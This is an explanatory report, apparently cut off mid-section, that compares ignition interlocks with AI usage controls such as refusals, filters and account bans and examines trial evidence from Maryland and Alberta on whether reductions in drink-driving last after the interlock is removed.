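# Technical restraints on human misuse and what happens when they are removed

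## How ignition interlocks and AI usage controls work

An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition that stops the engine from starting when the driver's breath contains more than a set amount of alcohol. Courts and licensing agencies in the United States, Australia and parts of Europe order people convicted of drink-driving to fit one, typically for six months to four years, and then let them remove it. The interlock is an example of a technical restraint, meaning a device or software that makes a harmful use impossible or harder, whatever the user wants. Other examples are a speed limiter on a van and the filter that keeps an AI chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

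Ignition interlocks are unusually useful for studying what people do once a machine no longer stops them from doing harm. Thousands of people have interlocks removed every year, and the police and courts continue to record what those people do afterwards. A driver who spends a year with an interlock may get into the habit of leaving the car at home on drinking nights, or may just wait for the year to end.

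### From the first breath to the removal date

The details of interlock schemes differ from place to place. Maryland's is a useful example because the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration's *Ignition Interlock Report FY 2024* (2025) gives a fuller account than most.

Before starting the car, the driver blows into the interlock's handset. In modern devices the breath passes over a fuel cell, which oxidises any alcohol and produces a small electric current. The device uses that current to estimate blood alcohol. In Maryland the car will not start if the reading is above 0.025% (grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood), less than a third of the state's ordinary legal limit of 0.08%. Most US states set the threshold at 0.02%, and the New South Wales Government's *Alcohol Interlock Program* in Australia sets it at zero.

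In practice, "zero" tends to mean "below 0.02%", because no sensor is perfect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, publishes tests that states can use to certify devices. Under NHTSA's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), a device must never block the car in 20 trials with alcohol-free breath. It may block the car at most once in 20 trials at 0.008%, and may let it start at most once in 20 at 0.032%. Between 0.008% and 0.032%, the device could either block a driver who has drunk very little or let them start the car.

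A lockout occurs each time the interlock prevents the car from starting. The consequences depend on local rules. The Florida Administrative Code's *15A-9.005 Specifications*, for example, requires a five-minute wait after the first failed test and counts the second as a violation.

A sober friend could give the breath sample that starts the car, or the driver could start drinking at the wheel, so the driver has to give further samples at random intervals while the engine is running. If the driver fails a retest, the device logs the failure and, in many places, sounds the horn or flashes the lights until the driver passes a test or switches off the engine. The device does not cut the engine itself, because that would be dangerous in traffic. An Iowa installer told NHTSA that the threat of the honking horn did more than anything else to stop drunk drivers from getting someone else to blow for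 them. Manufacturers tell drivers to pull over for retests, but one manufacturer, LifeSafer, estimated that 99% of retests happen while the car is moving.

A data recorder logs every start, stop and breath result, with the date and time. Maryland also requires a camera that photographs the person blowing into the device. Every 30 days the driver takes the car to a service centre, where a technician recalibrates the sensor and downloads the log. Software at the licensing agency flags possible violations, and staff review them. A driver who skips a service appointment can lose both their place in the scheme and their licence.

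Drivers who enter the programme also exchange their ordinary licence for one that is valid only for cars with an interlock. The device controls only the car it is fitted to, but the restricted licence makes it an offence to drive somebody else's car if it has no interlock.

A Maryland driver who opts into an interlock after failing or refusing a police breath test must keep it for 180 days or a year, and repeat offenders may have to keep it for up to three years. In New South Wales the period is 12 to 48 months. Maryland removes the device only after three months with no attempt to start the car at an alcohol reading of 0.04% or more (unless a second test within ten minutes is lower), no failed or missed retest left uncorrected by a prompt second test, and no missed service that shut the device down. A breach in that window moves the end date to three months after the breach. This is earned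 removal, in which the restraint comes off only after a period of good conduct. New South Wales reviews the last six months, and failed tests in that period can lead to a medical examination and six more months on the device. According to the *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) from the US campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), 21 states still do not require every offender to show compliance before returning a regular licence.

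At the end of Maryland's interlock programme, a driver goes in for a final data download, gets a letter of completion, swaps the restricted licence for a normal one and has the device removed. The car then no longer tests the driver's breath for alcohol. In the 2024 fiscal year, 5,296 people completed the programme.

### The device and the programme around it

An interlock programme combines the device with a restricted licence, monitoring, penalties and, in some cases, treatment. Most of what Maryland's programme does consists of these other measures rather than breath testing. Most studies of "interlocks" evaluate whole programmes, not the device alone.

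Drivers who enter the programme differ from those who serve a suspension in more than having a breath tester. They can drive legally to work, but they also pay roughly $75 to $100 a month, see a technician every 30 days, have a photograph on file for every breath, get a letter after each month with a violation, and risk losing their licence if the letters accumulate. If they have a lower rate of reoffending, meaning a new recorded drink-driving offence by someone already caught once, the reason may be the breath tester or any of these other differences.

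NHTSA faced the same distinction when it revised its specifications. It had proposed rules on emergency overrides and service intervals, and had taken a position on horns and lights. States and manufacturers objected that these were choices about how to run a programme. The agency agreed, kept its tests of device performance, and left the rest to the states, whose programmes have since diverged. The *Ignition Interlock Program Best Practices Guide, Edition 3*, from AAMVA, the association of North American licensing agencies, notes that every US jurisdiction has some kind of interlock law and that no "model program" exists.

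State interlock programmes vary widely in how they monitor drivers and respond to violations. Barrett, Robertson and Vanlaar (2023), in *State of the Practice of State Alcohol Ignition Interlock Programs*, gathered information from 38 state programmes. Thirty-five states required additional features such as cameras, GPS or real-time reporting. Thirty had an agency responsible for checking compliance, while two did not monitor drivers at all. Twelve states reported that penalties often followed violations, and five reported that they rarely did. A violation recorded by the same model of device may therefore prompt a response in one state and go unnoticed in another.

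Programme rules also change over time, which complicates research. Until recently Maryland expelled drivers who had violations in more than three monitoring periods, and in the 2024 fiscal year 1,814 people left the programme for non-compliance and did not return. In December 2025 the state announced that it may now add 30 days to a driver's time in the programme instead, or 90 days if the violation falls in the last three months. Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration's *Maryland Takes New Steps to Prevent Holiday Tragedies* describes the aim as "long-term behavior change". The new rule also changes who is in the programme, because some of the worst performers, who used to drop out and be suspended, will now stay on the device and may eventually finish. A study of Maryland drivers after removal would therefore cover a different mix of people before and after the rule change, even though the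 device is the same.

In the first phase of New South Wales's mandatory interlock programme, many eligible offenders did not install the device. Transport for NSW found that around eight in ten eligible offenders received an interlock order and two-thirds of those chose to install the device, which is a little over half of all eligible offenders. Nearly nine in ten participants then completed the interlock period. The evaluation attributes a reduction in reoffending to participation, but participation also includes a compulsory visit to a doctor before installation, so the device may not account for the whole reduction.

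### How many interlocks, and what a blocked start counts

Voas (2014), in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, dates the first demonstration car to 1970, but widespread use began only in the 1990s. Officers looked after police breath testers, whereas an interlock stays with a driver who may want to defeat it. Engineers needed years to build devices that could block tampering or at least reveal it.

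By June 2026, 34 US states and Washington, D.C. required an interlock after a first offence, by MADD's count. Barrett and colleagues had counted 36 states three years earlier, so the two counts apparently define the requirement differently. Police1's *Calif. passes bills to harshen DUI penalties* (2026) reported in October that a California bill to cover all first offenders had failed. In November 2026, Jervis's *Stop drink-drive repeat offenders with alcohol lock devices on their cars* reported that experts in Britain were still calling for interlocks.

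Counts of interlocks in use depend on the period they cover. MADD's *In-car Devices Used by 337,000 Drunk Driving Offenders in 2016* (2017) gives 337,030 for a single day in August 2016. Barrett and colleagues cite 614,626 for the same year, a figure that includes every interlock that was in a vehicle at any point that year. They estimate 676,089 for 2018 by applying the growth rate of 12 states to the whole country.

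The figures reported in newspapers count blocked starts, which MADD collects from the major interlock companies. In 2025 the devices blocked 2,656,155 attempts at 0.02% or above, including 336,883 at 0.08% or above. About seven in eight blocked attempts were therefore under the usual legal limit. Since December 2006 the total at 0.08% or above has reached 5,695,274. In MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), chief executive Stacey Stewart says that each of these blocked attempts "represents a drunk driving crash that may never happen".

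The 5.7 million blocked starts prevented far fewer than 5.7 million crashes, because most drunk trips end without one. The log also does not show what the driver did next. The driver may have gone to bed, called a taxi or taken another car.

The figure is also unreliable as a count of attempts. MADD reports 7,626 blocked starts at 0.08% or above in Maryland in 2024, while the state reports nearly 3,000 above 0.08% for its 2024 fiscal year. Neither source explains the gap, which is too large to come from the few months' difference between the calendar and fiscal years. Repeated tests might account for some of it. Under a rule like Florida's, a person who fails can try again after five minutes, and a company could log two failures as one attempt or two. The national total has also fallen, from 404,930 in 2023 to 336,883 in 2025. This could be because drivers are behaving better, fewer of them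 have interlocks, or the companies are reporting differently, and the count alone doesn't show which.

If blocked starts show anything about changed behaviour, they suggest that some drivers had not changed. Each blocked start at 0.08% means that someone tried to drive after drinking, with the device in front of them. Some will have misjudged how much alcohol was still in their blood from the night before, but others had kept their old habits. MADD itself says that people can relapse after the device is removed, and most of the early evaluations found that the benefit faded after removal.

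### The main AI usage controls

An AI usage control is any measure a provider uses to limit what people can do with an AI system. The five common kinds work quite differently.

**Trained refusals** are produced by training the model on examples until it declines certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. The restraint is part of the model's learned behaviour rather than a separate component, so its limits are imprecise and rewording a request can change whether the model refuses. The user sees a reply that declines, sometimes with a reason or a safer suggestion.

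**Filters on inputs and outputs.** A separate program, often a smaller model known as a classifier, scores the user's message before the main model answers it, or scores the answer before the user sees it. The system blocks the exchange if the score is above a certain threshold. This control most resembles the interlock because it has a measurement, a threshold and a lockout. But unlike the interlock, which measures a chemical, the filter has to infer danger from text, and a pharmacist and a poisoner can type the same question.

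A provider can ban a user's account when automated checks or human reviewers find that the user has broken the rules. A ban is more like a suspended licence than an interlock, because it withdraws the whole service, including lawful uses, and works only as long as the provider can recognise the user if they return.

**Age limits.** Providers block users below a certain age or give them a more restricted version. They may accept the date of birth a user enters, estimate age from how the person uses the service, or ask for an identity document.

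**Verified access tiers.** Some providers reserve certain capabilities for people whose identity, employer or purpose they have checked. A security researcher might get help finding software flaws when an anonymous user would not. This is a little like earned removal, since the restraint loosens for a particular person, but access usually depends more on credentials than on a clean record under the tighter rules.

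Courts order interlocks for people who have already offended, while AI refusals and filters apply to everyone. Most of the people who run into them never meant any harm.

Ignition interlocks and AI usage controls are not closely alike, but the comparison is useful because records make it possible to study what drivers do after an interlock is removed. An interlock comes off a particular car on a known date. The licensing agency records that date and the courts record any later conviction, so a researcher can link the two and compare the driver with similar offenders who never had the device. AI controls rarely allow this. When a provider replaces a model, the refusals change for all its users at once, which leaves no comparison group. When a banned user moves to another company's model, the first company's logs no longer cover what they do. An age limit lifts on a known date, the user's birthday,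 but no court or registry records what the user asks for afterwards. Drink-driving records are also very incomplete, since the police catch only some drunk drivers, but they continue after the interlock is removed and are not kept by the company that made it.

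## What it means to change behaviour and not only suppress it

A driver who keeps a clean record for two years after an ignition interlock comes off may have changed, or may never have been likely to offend again. We can't tell which from the record, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the interlock.

### Suppression, carryover and rebound

Suppression is a fall in misuse that lasts only while the restraint is in place. Criminologists call it incapacitation. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, a systematic review for the US Guide to Community Preventive Services, describes interlocks as a "temporary form of incapacitation".

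A carryover effect is a lower rate of misuse after removal than the same people would have shown with no restraint in their past. A rebound is a higher rate than they would have shown. A control group stands in for "the same people", and one formula covers both outcomes:

Carryover = 1 − (restrained group's rate after removal ÷ control group's rate in the same period)

A positive result after the device is turned off is a carryover, and a negative one is a rebound. If misuse fell while the device was on but the result afterwards is zero, the device only suppressed misuse.

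Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues randomly assigned 1,927 Maryland drivers to a two-year interlock programme or to the state's usual probation monitoring (*Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers with multiple alcohol offenses*, 2010). In the two years after the programme ended, 78 of the 944 drivers in the interlock group reoffended (8.3%), against 110 of the 983 in the control group (11.2%). The interlock group's rate was therefore 26% lower. This is the programme's carryover, and its margin of error runs from roughly zero to 42%.

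Comparing the same drivers before and after removal gives the wrong answer. *The Alberta Interlock Program* (Voas, Marques and colleagues, 1999) followed Canadian offenders who had interlocks. Among those with two offences, 0.85% reoffended within 24 months while the interlock was on, and 7.05% did so within 24 months of its removal. This eightfold rise is not evidence of a rebound, because similar drivers who had never had an interlock, and who had got their licences back, reoffended at a rate of 7.32%. The interlock reduced offending while it was installed, but the formula gives a carryover of 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

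The control group must also be free to drive. Alberta had a second comparison group, whose licences were still suspended, and only 3.94% of them reoffended in the same period. Suspended drivers drive less, so the −79% that the formula gives against this group is not good evidence of a rebound. The Maryland control group has a milder version of this problem, because its members spent the first two years reporting to probation monitors, who gave them breath tests and checked that they attended treatment or self-help meetings. The 26% is therefore a carryover relative to probation. If probation had a lasting benefit, the carryover relative to no restraint would be larger.

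### Four routes to a lasting effect

Misuse could stay lower after a restraint is removed because the restraint left people with fear, a routine, better judgement or a weaker wish to drink. Each of these effects would last under different conditions.

Fear is the simplest reason for a driver to change: he does not want another year of monthly bills and breath tests in front of passengers. There is some evidence that punishment works this way for drink-driving. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers whose blood alcohol was just above the legal threshold with drivers just below it, who should be nearly identical except for the penalty. Being above the threshold lowered reoffending by up to 2 percentage points, or 17%. Being above the higher threshold for aggravated drink-driving lowered it by another percentage point. Shapiro and Votey, in *Deterrence and Subjective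 Probabilities of Arrest*, analysed all drunk-driving arrests in Sweden from 1976 to 1979 and found that an arrest made a person less likely to drive drunk again. They suggest that after an arrest, people think another one would be more likely or more unpleasant than they had thought before.

BOCSAR, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, reports limited evidence that harsher penalties deter the people who receive them, but strong evidence for measures, such as random breath testing, that make drivers expect to be caught. A driver with an interlock is almost certain to fail a test after drinking, but once the device is removed, the same driver will rarely meet a police officer. The fear of being caught that drivers learn while using an interlock could therefore fade as they notice how rarely anyone is stopped.

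After a year of taking taxis, drinking at home or handing the keys to a partner, the driver may carry on doing so out of habit, without police enforcement. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of passed and failed breath tests may have conditioned drivers in a way that one year had not. But a routine depends on circumstances, and moving to a village with no taxis could end it.

The third route is better judgement of one's own state. A driver who assumed that six hours of sleep would clear a heavy evening's drinking may learn from a failed test that it doesn't. This can only help people who misjudge how drunk they are, and many drunk drivers know. *Drinking and Driving Trips, Stops by the Police, and Arrests* (Zador, Krawchuck and Moore, 2000) estimates from a survey of 4,008 Americans that drivers made 90 million trips in 1995 when they thought they were over the legal limit. Better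 judgement would have prevented few of those trips. The survey could not count trips by drivers who were over the limit without realising it, so it does not show which group is larger.

Finally, the driver may want to drink less. An interlock is poorly suited to achieving this. *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) describes the device as a control on the combination of drinking and driving, not on either one separately. Someone who drinks a bottle of whisky at home every night and drives only when sober will never fail a test. *How effective is an alcohol interlock in preventing risky road user behaviour?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, cites Swedish results that suggest more lasting change where a programme also treats the alcohol problem and continues medical check-ups after the device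 is removed.

All four routes lower the reoffending rate, so other data would be needed to tell them apart. If fear is at work, the benefit should be smaller where policing is light. If better judgement is at work, offences should fall mainly among people who are slightly over the limit, such as on the morning after, and much less among drivers who leave a bar at 2 a.m. knowing they are drunk. If people have less desire to drink, medical tests should show lower alcohol use, and drink-driving should fall too.

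### Three awkward drivers

Suppose a driver drinks as much as before but now books a taxi before going out. If the driver would otherwise have driven, and keeps booking taxis after the interlock is removed, this is a carryover effect, because the restraint targets drink-driving and there is less of it. A doctor treating the driver for alcohol dependence would see no improvement, and a study that measured only drinking would miss the change.

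A second driver stays sober at the wheel only because of a mark on the licence. Maryland printed the interlock restriction in bold red letters on the front, where any police officer would see it. Even drivers who had a waiver because they had no car to fit with an interlock carried this licence. No device stops these drivers from driving drunk, but the effect is still suppression, because the red letters are part of the programme and are gone once the driver gets an ordinary licence back. There is a carryover effect only if the driver stays sober at the wheel after that.

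The "after removal" period therefore has to begin when the last part of the programme ends, though in practice the boundary can be unclear. In Beck and colleagues' trial, the restriction lasted one year, and most drivers then had the interlock removed. But two of the 24 people in the interlock group who reoffended in the second year still had the device in their cars.

The third driver borrows a brother's car on drinking nights. This is displacement, meaning misuse that moves to an unrestrained car, account or AI model instead of stopping. The interlock log would not include these trips, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly record suppression. Police records are a better measure because an arrest in the brother's car counts the same as any other. If the driver goes back to drink-driving in their own car after the interlock is removed, the carryover is zero.

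Drivers might also spend the interlock year learning to avoid being caught, for instance by working out which roads the police watch. If they keep using that knowledge after the device is removed, arrests will fall while drunk trips continue, and anyone using the formula will infer a carryover effect that does not exist.

### How a shrinking pool can look like a rebound

Even with perfect records and random assignment, a common way of counting offences can show a rebound that did not happen. Many studies follow each driver only until the first new offence, so the drivers still being counted in the two groups gradually become less alike.

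A hypothetical pool of 1,000 drivers contains 100 high-risk drivers, who each have a 50% chance of offending in any year, and 900 others, who each have a 1% chance. Anyone who offends leaves the pool. In an identical second pool, every driver has an interlock for the first year only. It blocks 80% of offences, which cuts the yearly risks to 10% and 0.2% without changing the drivers themselves. When it comes off, everyone left goes back to their original risk.

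| | No interlock | Interlock in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders in year one | 59 | 12 |
| High-risk drivers left | 50 | 90 |
| All drivers left | 941 | 988 |
| Offenders in year two | 34 | 54 |
| Year-two rate among those left | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Offenders over both years | 93 | 66 |

Without the interlock, 50 high-risk and 9 low-risk drivers offend in year one, which removes half of the high-risk group. With it, only about 10 high-risk and 2 low-risk drivers offend, so 90 high-risk drivers remain at the start of year two. Half of them then offend. No driver has become more likely to offend, but putting the unrounded year-two rates into the formula gives −52%, which looks like a large rebound. The interlock group looks worse only because it still includes high-risk drivers of the kind who had already offended and been removed from the control group.

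Medical statisticians know this problem, which Dumas and Stensrud (2025) call "depletion of the susceptibles" in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*. In *How to interpret hazard ratios*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) give an example in which a treatment halves the death rate of both high-risk and low-risk patients throughout the trial. The treatment nonetheless appears to wear off when treated survivors are compared with untreated survivors, because it has kept more of the high-risk patients alive.

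The same effect can hide a real improvement. Suppose the interlock in the example had lowered every driver's risk by 34% after removal. The year-two rates would then be 3.6% in both groups, and a researcher would report that the benefit had vanished. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, simulated a similar situation with 20,000 people. After a set date, the treated and untreated survivors had almost the same event rate (a ratio of 1.03), although the treatment was still lowering everyone's risk. A finding of "no difference after removal" is therefore weaker evidence against a carryover effect than it appears, at least when the study has dropped earlier offenders.

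Bartlett and colleagues, like Dumas and Stensrud, recommend comparing the share of each original group that has had an event by a chosen date. In the example, 66 drivers with the interlock had offended after two years, against 93 without it, so the interlock did good overall. This comparison is fair, but it combines the restrained year with the unrestrained one, so it cannot isolate a carryover. To isolate it, a researcher would have to count year-two offences by all 1,000 drivers, including those who had already offended. If earlier offenders kept their original risks, each group would have 59 offenders in year two, which correctly gives a carryover of zero.

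A real offender's risk can change after an arrest, which can bring a suspension, a jail term or another interlock. More of the control group will be under one of these restraints in year two, which lowers its rate and makes any carryover look smaller than it is. Rauch and colleagues calculated their 26% with every assigned driver in the denominator, so the shrinking pool did not produce it. The bias from these restraints would, if anything, have lowered that figure.

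Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* that people worry too much about this distortion. In their simulations it was large only when the hidden differences in risk were extreme and events were common. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, even a hidden factor that multiplied risk by ten shrank the year-by-year estimates by no more than 18%. The high-risk drivers in the made-up example above are 50 times as likely to offend as the rest. If their yearly risk were 20% and everyone else's 2%, a tenfold difference, the false rebound would fall from 52% to 7%.

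In the trial by Beck and colleagues, 24 of the 681 remaining interlock drivers reoffended in the second year, after the restriction ended, against 17 of the 643 remaining control drivers. The formula gives a rebound of 33%. But 46 control drivers had already been removed from the count for offending in year one, compared with 17 interlock drivers. The interlock pool may therefore have contained about 29 extra people who would otherwise have offended already. If about a quarter of them offended in year two, they would account for the whole gap of seven offenders. That is much higher than the control group's first-year rate of 6.7%, so these extra people probably explain only part of the gap. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

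### Volunteers and refusers

Most interlock studies did not assign drivers at random. They compared drivers who took an interlock with drivers who did not, and the two groups differ in more than the device. In Alberta, only 8.9% of eligible offenders took part, and 94% of those had volunteered. Volunteers may be unusually determined to reform, in which case a low reoffending rate after removal would look like a carryover effect even if the device had taught them nothing. Or they may need the car every day and drive far more than those who refuse, which would make a real carryover effect harder to see.

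Eligibility rules also filter people. An Alberta offender who was caught again while still suspended could not enter the programme, so everyone who got an interlock had already kept a clean record for months or years. The excluded drivers were more likely to reoffend. Among drivers with two offences, 10.5% of the excluded group reoffended in the period after the interlock, against about 7% of both the interlock group and the relicensed comparison drivers. Voas and colleagues therefore required the same clean period for their comparison group. They could also account for age, sex and earlier offences, but not for motivation or drinking habits.

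One argument is that selection cannot explain the low offending during the programme, because the same volunteers offended far more once the device was gone. This is a good reason to think the device suppressed offending, but it does not settle whether the effect carried over after removal. Equal offending rates in volunteers and refusers after removal would conceal a rebound if the volunteers were naturally safer, or a carryover effect if they were naturally riskier.

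Random assignment solves this only if researchers compare the groups as assigned. In the Maryland trial by Rauch and colleagues, 56% of the drivers assigned to interlocks had one for the whole period, and 22% never complied and stayed suspended. During the programme, the drivers who installed the device had 0.49 times the control group's risk of reoffending, while those who never complied had 1.31 times the risk. The reduction in risk across everyone assigned to the programme was 31%, but it would appear to be 51% if researchers compared only the installers with the control group.

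The 31% comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they had the device fitted. This keeps the two groups comparable, but it measures the effect of assigning people to an interlock programme, so it may understate the device's effect on those who use it.

### The trips that nobody records

Very few drunk-driving trips lead to an arrest, so a clean record is weak evidence about whether any one person drives drunk. Zador and colleagues estimated one arrest for every 88 trips over the legal limit, and one for every 772 trips within two hours of drinking. Beck and colleagues cite studies that put the odds lower, at no more than one arrest for every 200 drunk trips. Even at one arrest per 88 trips, a driver who makes 20 trips over the limit every year has a 63% chance of avoiding arrest for two years, assuming that each trip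 carries the same risk.

Arrest records are better suited to comparing groups than to judging individual drivers. If the police catch one trip in 88 in both groups, the undetected trips cancel out when one group's rate is divided by the other's, and the carryover formula still works. The result is less precise, however, because a study of hundreds of drivers may depend on a few dozen arrests, as the seven-person gap in the trial by Beck and colleagues shows. Rauch and colleagues also found that a violation could take up to 1.75 years to reach a Maryland driver's record, and they waited about six years after the last driver enrolled before analysing reoffending.

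The errors do not cancel when the chance of being caught differs between the groups, and a larger study does not reduce the resulting bias. Drivers who have learned to avoid the police will look reformed, while those whom officers recognise from an earlier arrest may look worse than they are.

One way to check whether drivers have changed is to ask them. Newswise's *Ignition Interlock Devices Help Reduce DUI in Short Term* describes a study in which researchers interviewed 153 convicted drivers in upstate New York around the time the interlock was installed, while it was in place and after it was removed. The interviews covered daily drinking and whether the person had driven within two hours of it, so the researchers could count trips that the police never saw. But people misreport in both directions. When Zador and colleagues compared survey answers with FBI figures, boys of 16 and 17 reported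 far more drink-driving arrests than the police had recorded, and men of 55 and over reported fewer.

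## The two Maryland trials and the early reviews

Researchers in Maryland ran two randomised trials that kept counting offences after the interlock restriction ended, and the results appear to conflict. After a one-year restriction, drivers reoffended at least as often as the control group, but after a two-year restriction they reoffended about a quarter less often. The early reviews, which concluded that the benefit ends when the device comes off, included only the one-year trial.

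### One year of restriction

Beck and colleagues studied 1,387 drivers with at least two alcohol offences in the previous five years or three in the previous ten. They averaged 3.6 offences each. All of them had lost their licences and applied to get them back, and a board of doctors had agreed that they were complying with treatment and had recovered enough to drive. Because these drivers wanted to drive legally and had already done something about their drinking, the results may not hold for offenders who never apply.

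The researchers randomly assigned 698 drivers to a 12-month interlock restriction and 689 to the state's usual conditions. The interlock group had 45 days to fit the device. Of that group, 57% fitted one, and 23% signed a waiver promising to drive only cars that had one. Another 7% did each for part of the year, and 14% did neither and stayed suspended. Fewer than half of those who fitted a device did so in the first month, so many drivers had it for well under a year.

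| Period | Interlock group | Control group | Difference in a group of 698 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, restriction on | 17 reoffended (2.4%) | 46 reoffended (6.7%) | 30 fewer |
| Year two, restriction off | 24 reoffended (3.5%) | 17 reoffended (2.6%) | 7 more |
| Both years | 41 reoffended (5.9%) | 63 reoffended (9.1%) | 23 fewer |

The last column scales the control group from 689 drivers to 698. The year-two percentages exclude drivers who reoffended in year one.

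The restriction cut the risk of reoffending by 64% in year one (margin of error 37% to 79%) and by 36% over both years (6% to 56%). The apparent 33% rebound in year two is much less certain. Its margin of error runs from a 28% lower risk to a 146% higher one, so the trial could have missed a useful carryover of the benefit or a large rebound.

The removal of interlocks is a poor explanation for the rise in reoffending in year two. Among drivers who had fitted an interlock, 10 reoffended in year one and 14 in year two. Among those who had signed a waiver, the number rose from two to nine. Most drivers in the waiver group had no device to remove, but their licence restriction had ended, and it may have been keeping some of them from driving drunk, or from driving at all. The numbers are too small to establish why reoffending rose.

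Beck and colleagues concluded that some chronic offenders may need the restriction for more than a year, "perhaps indefinitely".

### Harm prevented stays prevented

Even if the seven extra offenders in year two were a real rebound, and not chance or an artefact of who remained in the count, the programme still did good. There were 30 fewer offenders in year one and seven more in year two, which leaves 23 fewer overall. Removing the interlock later also does not undo any crashes it prevented while it was installed.

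This is true even if nobody changed. A driver who returns to their old risk after the interlock is removed has still done less harm for a year. Drivers would cancel that benefit only if they became worse than they would otherwise have been and stayed worse for long enough. At seven extra offenders a year, the interlock group would take a little over three more years to lose its lead of 23. Beck and colleagues stopped counting after year two, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted.

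Zador and colleagues estimate that police make one arrest per 88 drunk trips. At that rate, 23 fewer offenders would mean about 2,000 fewer drunk trips. Beck and colleagues cite one arrest per 200 trips, which would mean 4,600 fewer. Both calculations assume that the police were equally likely to catch drivers from either group.

Crashes matter as well as offences, because interlocks let people drive who would otherwise be suspended. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, the Community Guide review, includes a Californian study in which interlock drivers were 84% more likely to crash than matched drivers without one, though their crash rate was about normal for California. In Quebec, first offenders with interlocks had 3.6 times as many crashes as the comparison group, but no clear excess of single-vehicle crashes at night,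 which researchers use as a stand-in for drunk crashes. The most likely explanation is that people with interlocks drive more, mostly while sober.

This matters less in Maryland, where the control group could drive legally too. Within a year, 81% of the interlock group and 87% of the control group had their licences back. The trial did not count crashes, but there is no obvious reason to expect many more sober crashes in the interlock group than in the control group.

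### Two years of restriction

Rauch and colleagues enrolled the 1,927 drivers in their trial in 2000 and 2001. William Rauch had designed the earlier one-year trial and done most of its statistics. The new trial doubled both the restriction period and the follow-up period after it, from one year to two. The drivers were again repeat offenders whom the medical board had approved, and they averaged 3.3 previous offences.

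The interlock group's risk of reoffending was 36% lower than the control group's during the restriction, 26% lower in the two years afterwards and 32% lower over all four years. These figures adjust for age, sex, race and previous offences. In the raw counts, the reduction was slightly smaller during the restriction, at 31%, and about the same as the adjusted figure afterwards.

The 26% is the most important number, but it is not very certain. Its p-value is 0.038, so if the programme had no lasting effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 26 trials. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 44%, so the true carryover could be too small to matter or nearly as large as the effect of the restriction itself.

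For a group of 944, the size of the interlock group, the trial's results amount to about 29 fewer offences during the restriction and 28 fewer afterwards. The paper describes these counts as violations in one place and as drivers in another, so some people may be counted more than once. If the estimate is right, about half the benefit came after the programme ended, and an evaluation that stopped when the interlocks were removed would have missed that half.

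The after-removal figures here include every assigned driver, unlike the second-year comparison in the one-year trial, so the carryover did not result from a shrinking pool of drivers.

### A carryover with almost nobody watching

The most puzzling thing about the two-year trial is how badly the state ran the programme. During the one-year trial, staff at the Motor Vehicle Administration had watched drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules or sent them back to the medical board. By the two-year trial, the staff had all changed and enforcement had almost stopped. Drivers could disconnect the interlock, refuse retests or repeatedly blow over the legal limit without any penalty. At the end of the two years, they got a letter of congratulation and a full licence.

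Rauch and colleagues think this is the main reason the reduction during the restriction fell from 64% in the one-year trial to 36% in theirs. The gap between the groups widened over the two years, which counts against another explanation they considered, that the effect wore off over the longer period. More drivers failed to comply than in the one-year trial, 22% against 14%, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the reduction was also smaller among drivers who installed the device. Their risk was 51% below the control group's, compared with 62% below in the one-year trial.

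So the programme that suppressed drink-driving less while it was running seems to have had the lasting effect. If drivers had changed because they feared the licensing agency, the programme that suppressed it more should have had that effect.

Rauch and colleagues suggest conditioning as an explanation. Someone who has often driven home drunk without being stopped has learned that it is safe. With an interlock, the driver learns the opposite, because the car starts after a sober breath but not after a drunk one, immediately and every time, whether or not anybody at the agency reads the log. Two years of this gives a driver about twice as much practice as one year. The idea fits the puzzle quite well because the learning does not depend on enforcement.

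There are several reasons to doubt that conditioning explains the reduction after removal. Only 56% of the interlock group had the device for the full two years, and conditioning can't work on people who never blew into one. If those 56% were the only drivers who changed, and their underlying risk was average, their risk after removal would have to be about 46% lower to produce a 26% reduction across the whole group. While the device was in the car, the same drivers' risk was 51% lower than the control group's, so conditioning would have to preserve almost the entire effect of a machine that physically stops the car. Including the 12% who had the device for part of the time lowers the required reduction to 38%, which is still large. The calculation is rough, because people who install an interlock differ from people who don't. The margin of error also allows for a smaller true carryover,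 which would make conditioning more plausible but leave less to explain.

Drivers also know when the device has been removed. Someone who has learned that the car won't start after three beers will discover that it now does the first time they try. For the effect to last, drivers must have formed a habit, such as leaving the car at home on Fridays. Rauch and colleagues did not interview drivers or report how the drivers' breath-test results changed over time, so there is no direct evidence of such habits.

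Finally, nobody randomly assigned drivers to a one-year or two-year restriction. Besides the length of the restriction, the trials differed in timing and staff, and Maryland lowered its legal limit from 0.10% to 0.08% in October 2001, during the two-year trial. Rauch and colleagues also regarded the role of monitoring as unproven, and ran a third Maryland trial to test it.

Continued suspension of the 22% who never complied seems unlikely to explain the interlock group's lower rate after the programme. If these drivers had stayed suspended and driven less, the lower rate would reflect continued suppression and not a carryover. But they reoffended more than the control group during the programme, so suspension doesn't seem to have kept them from driving drunk, and it would be odd if it had started to work later.

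### What the control groups were doing

Neither trial compared interlocks with doing nothing. The control drivers in the two-year trial, and most of those in the one-year trial, had to report to a monitor and held licences that banned them from driving after drinking any alcohol.

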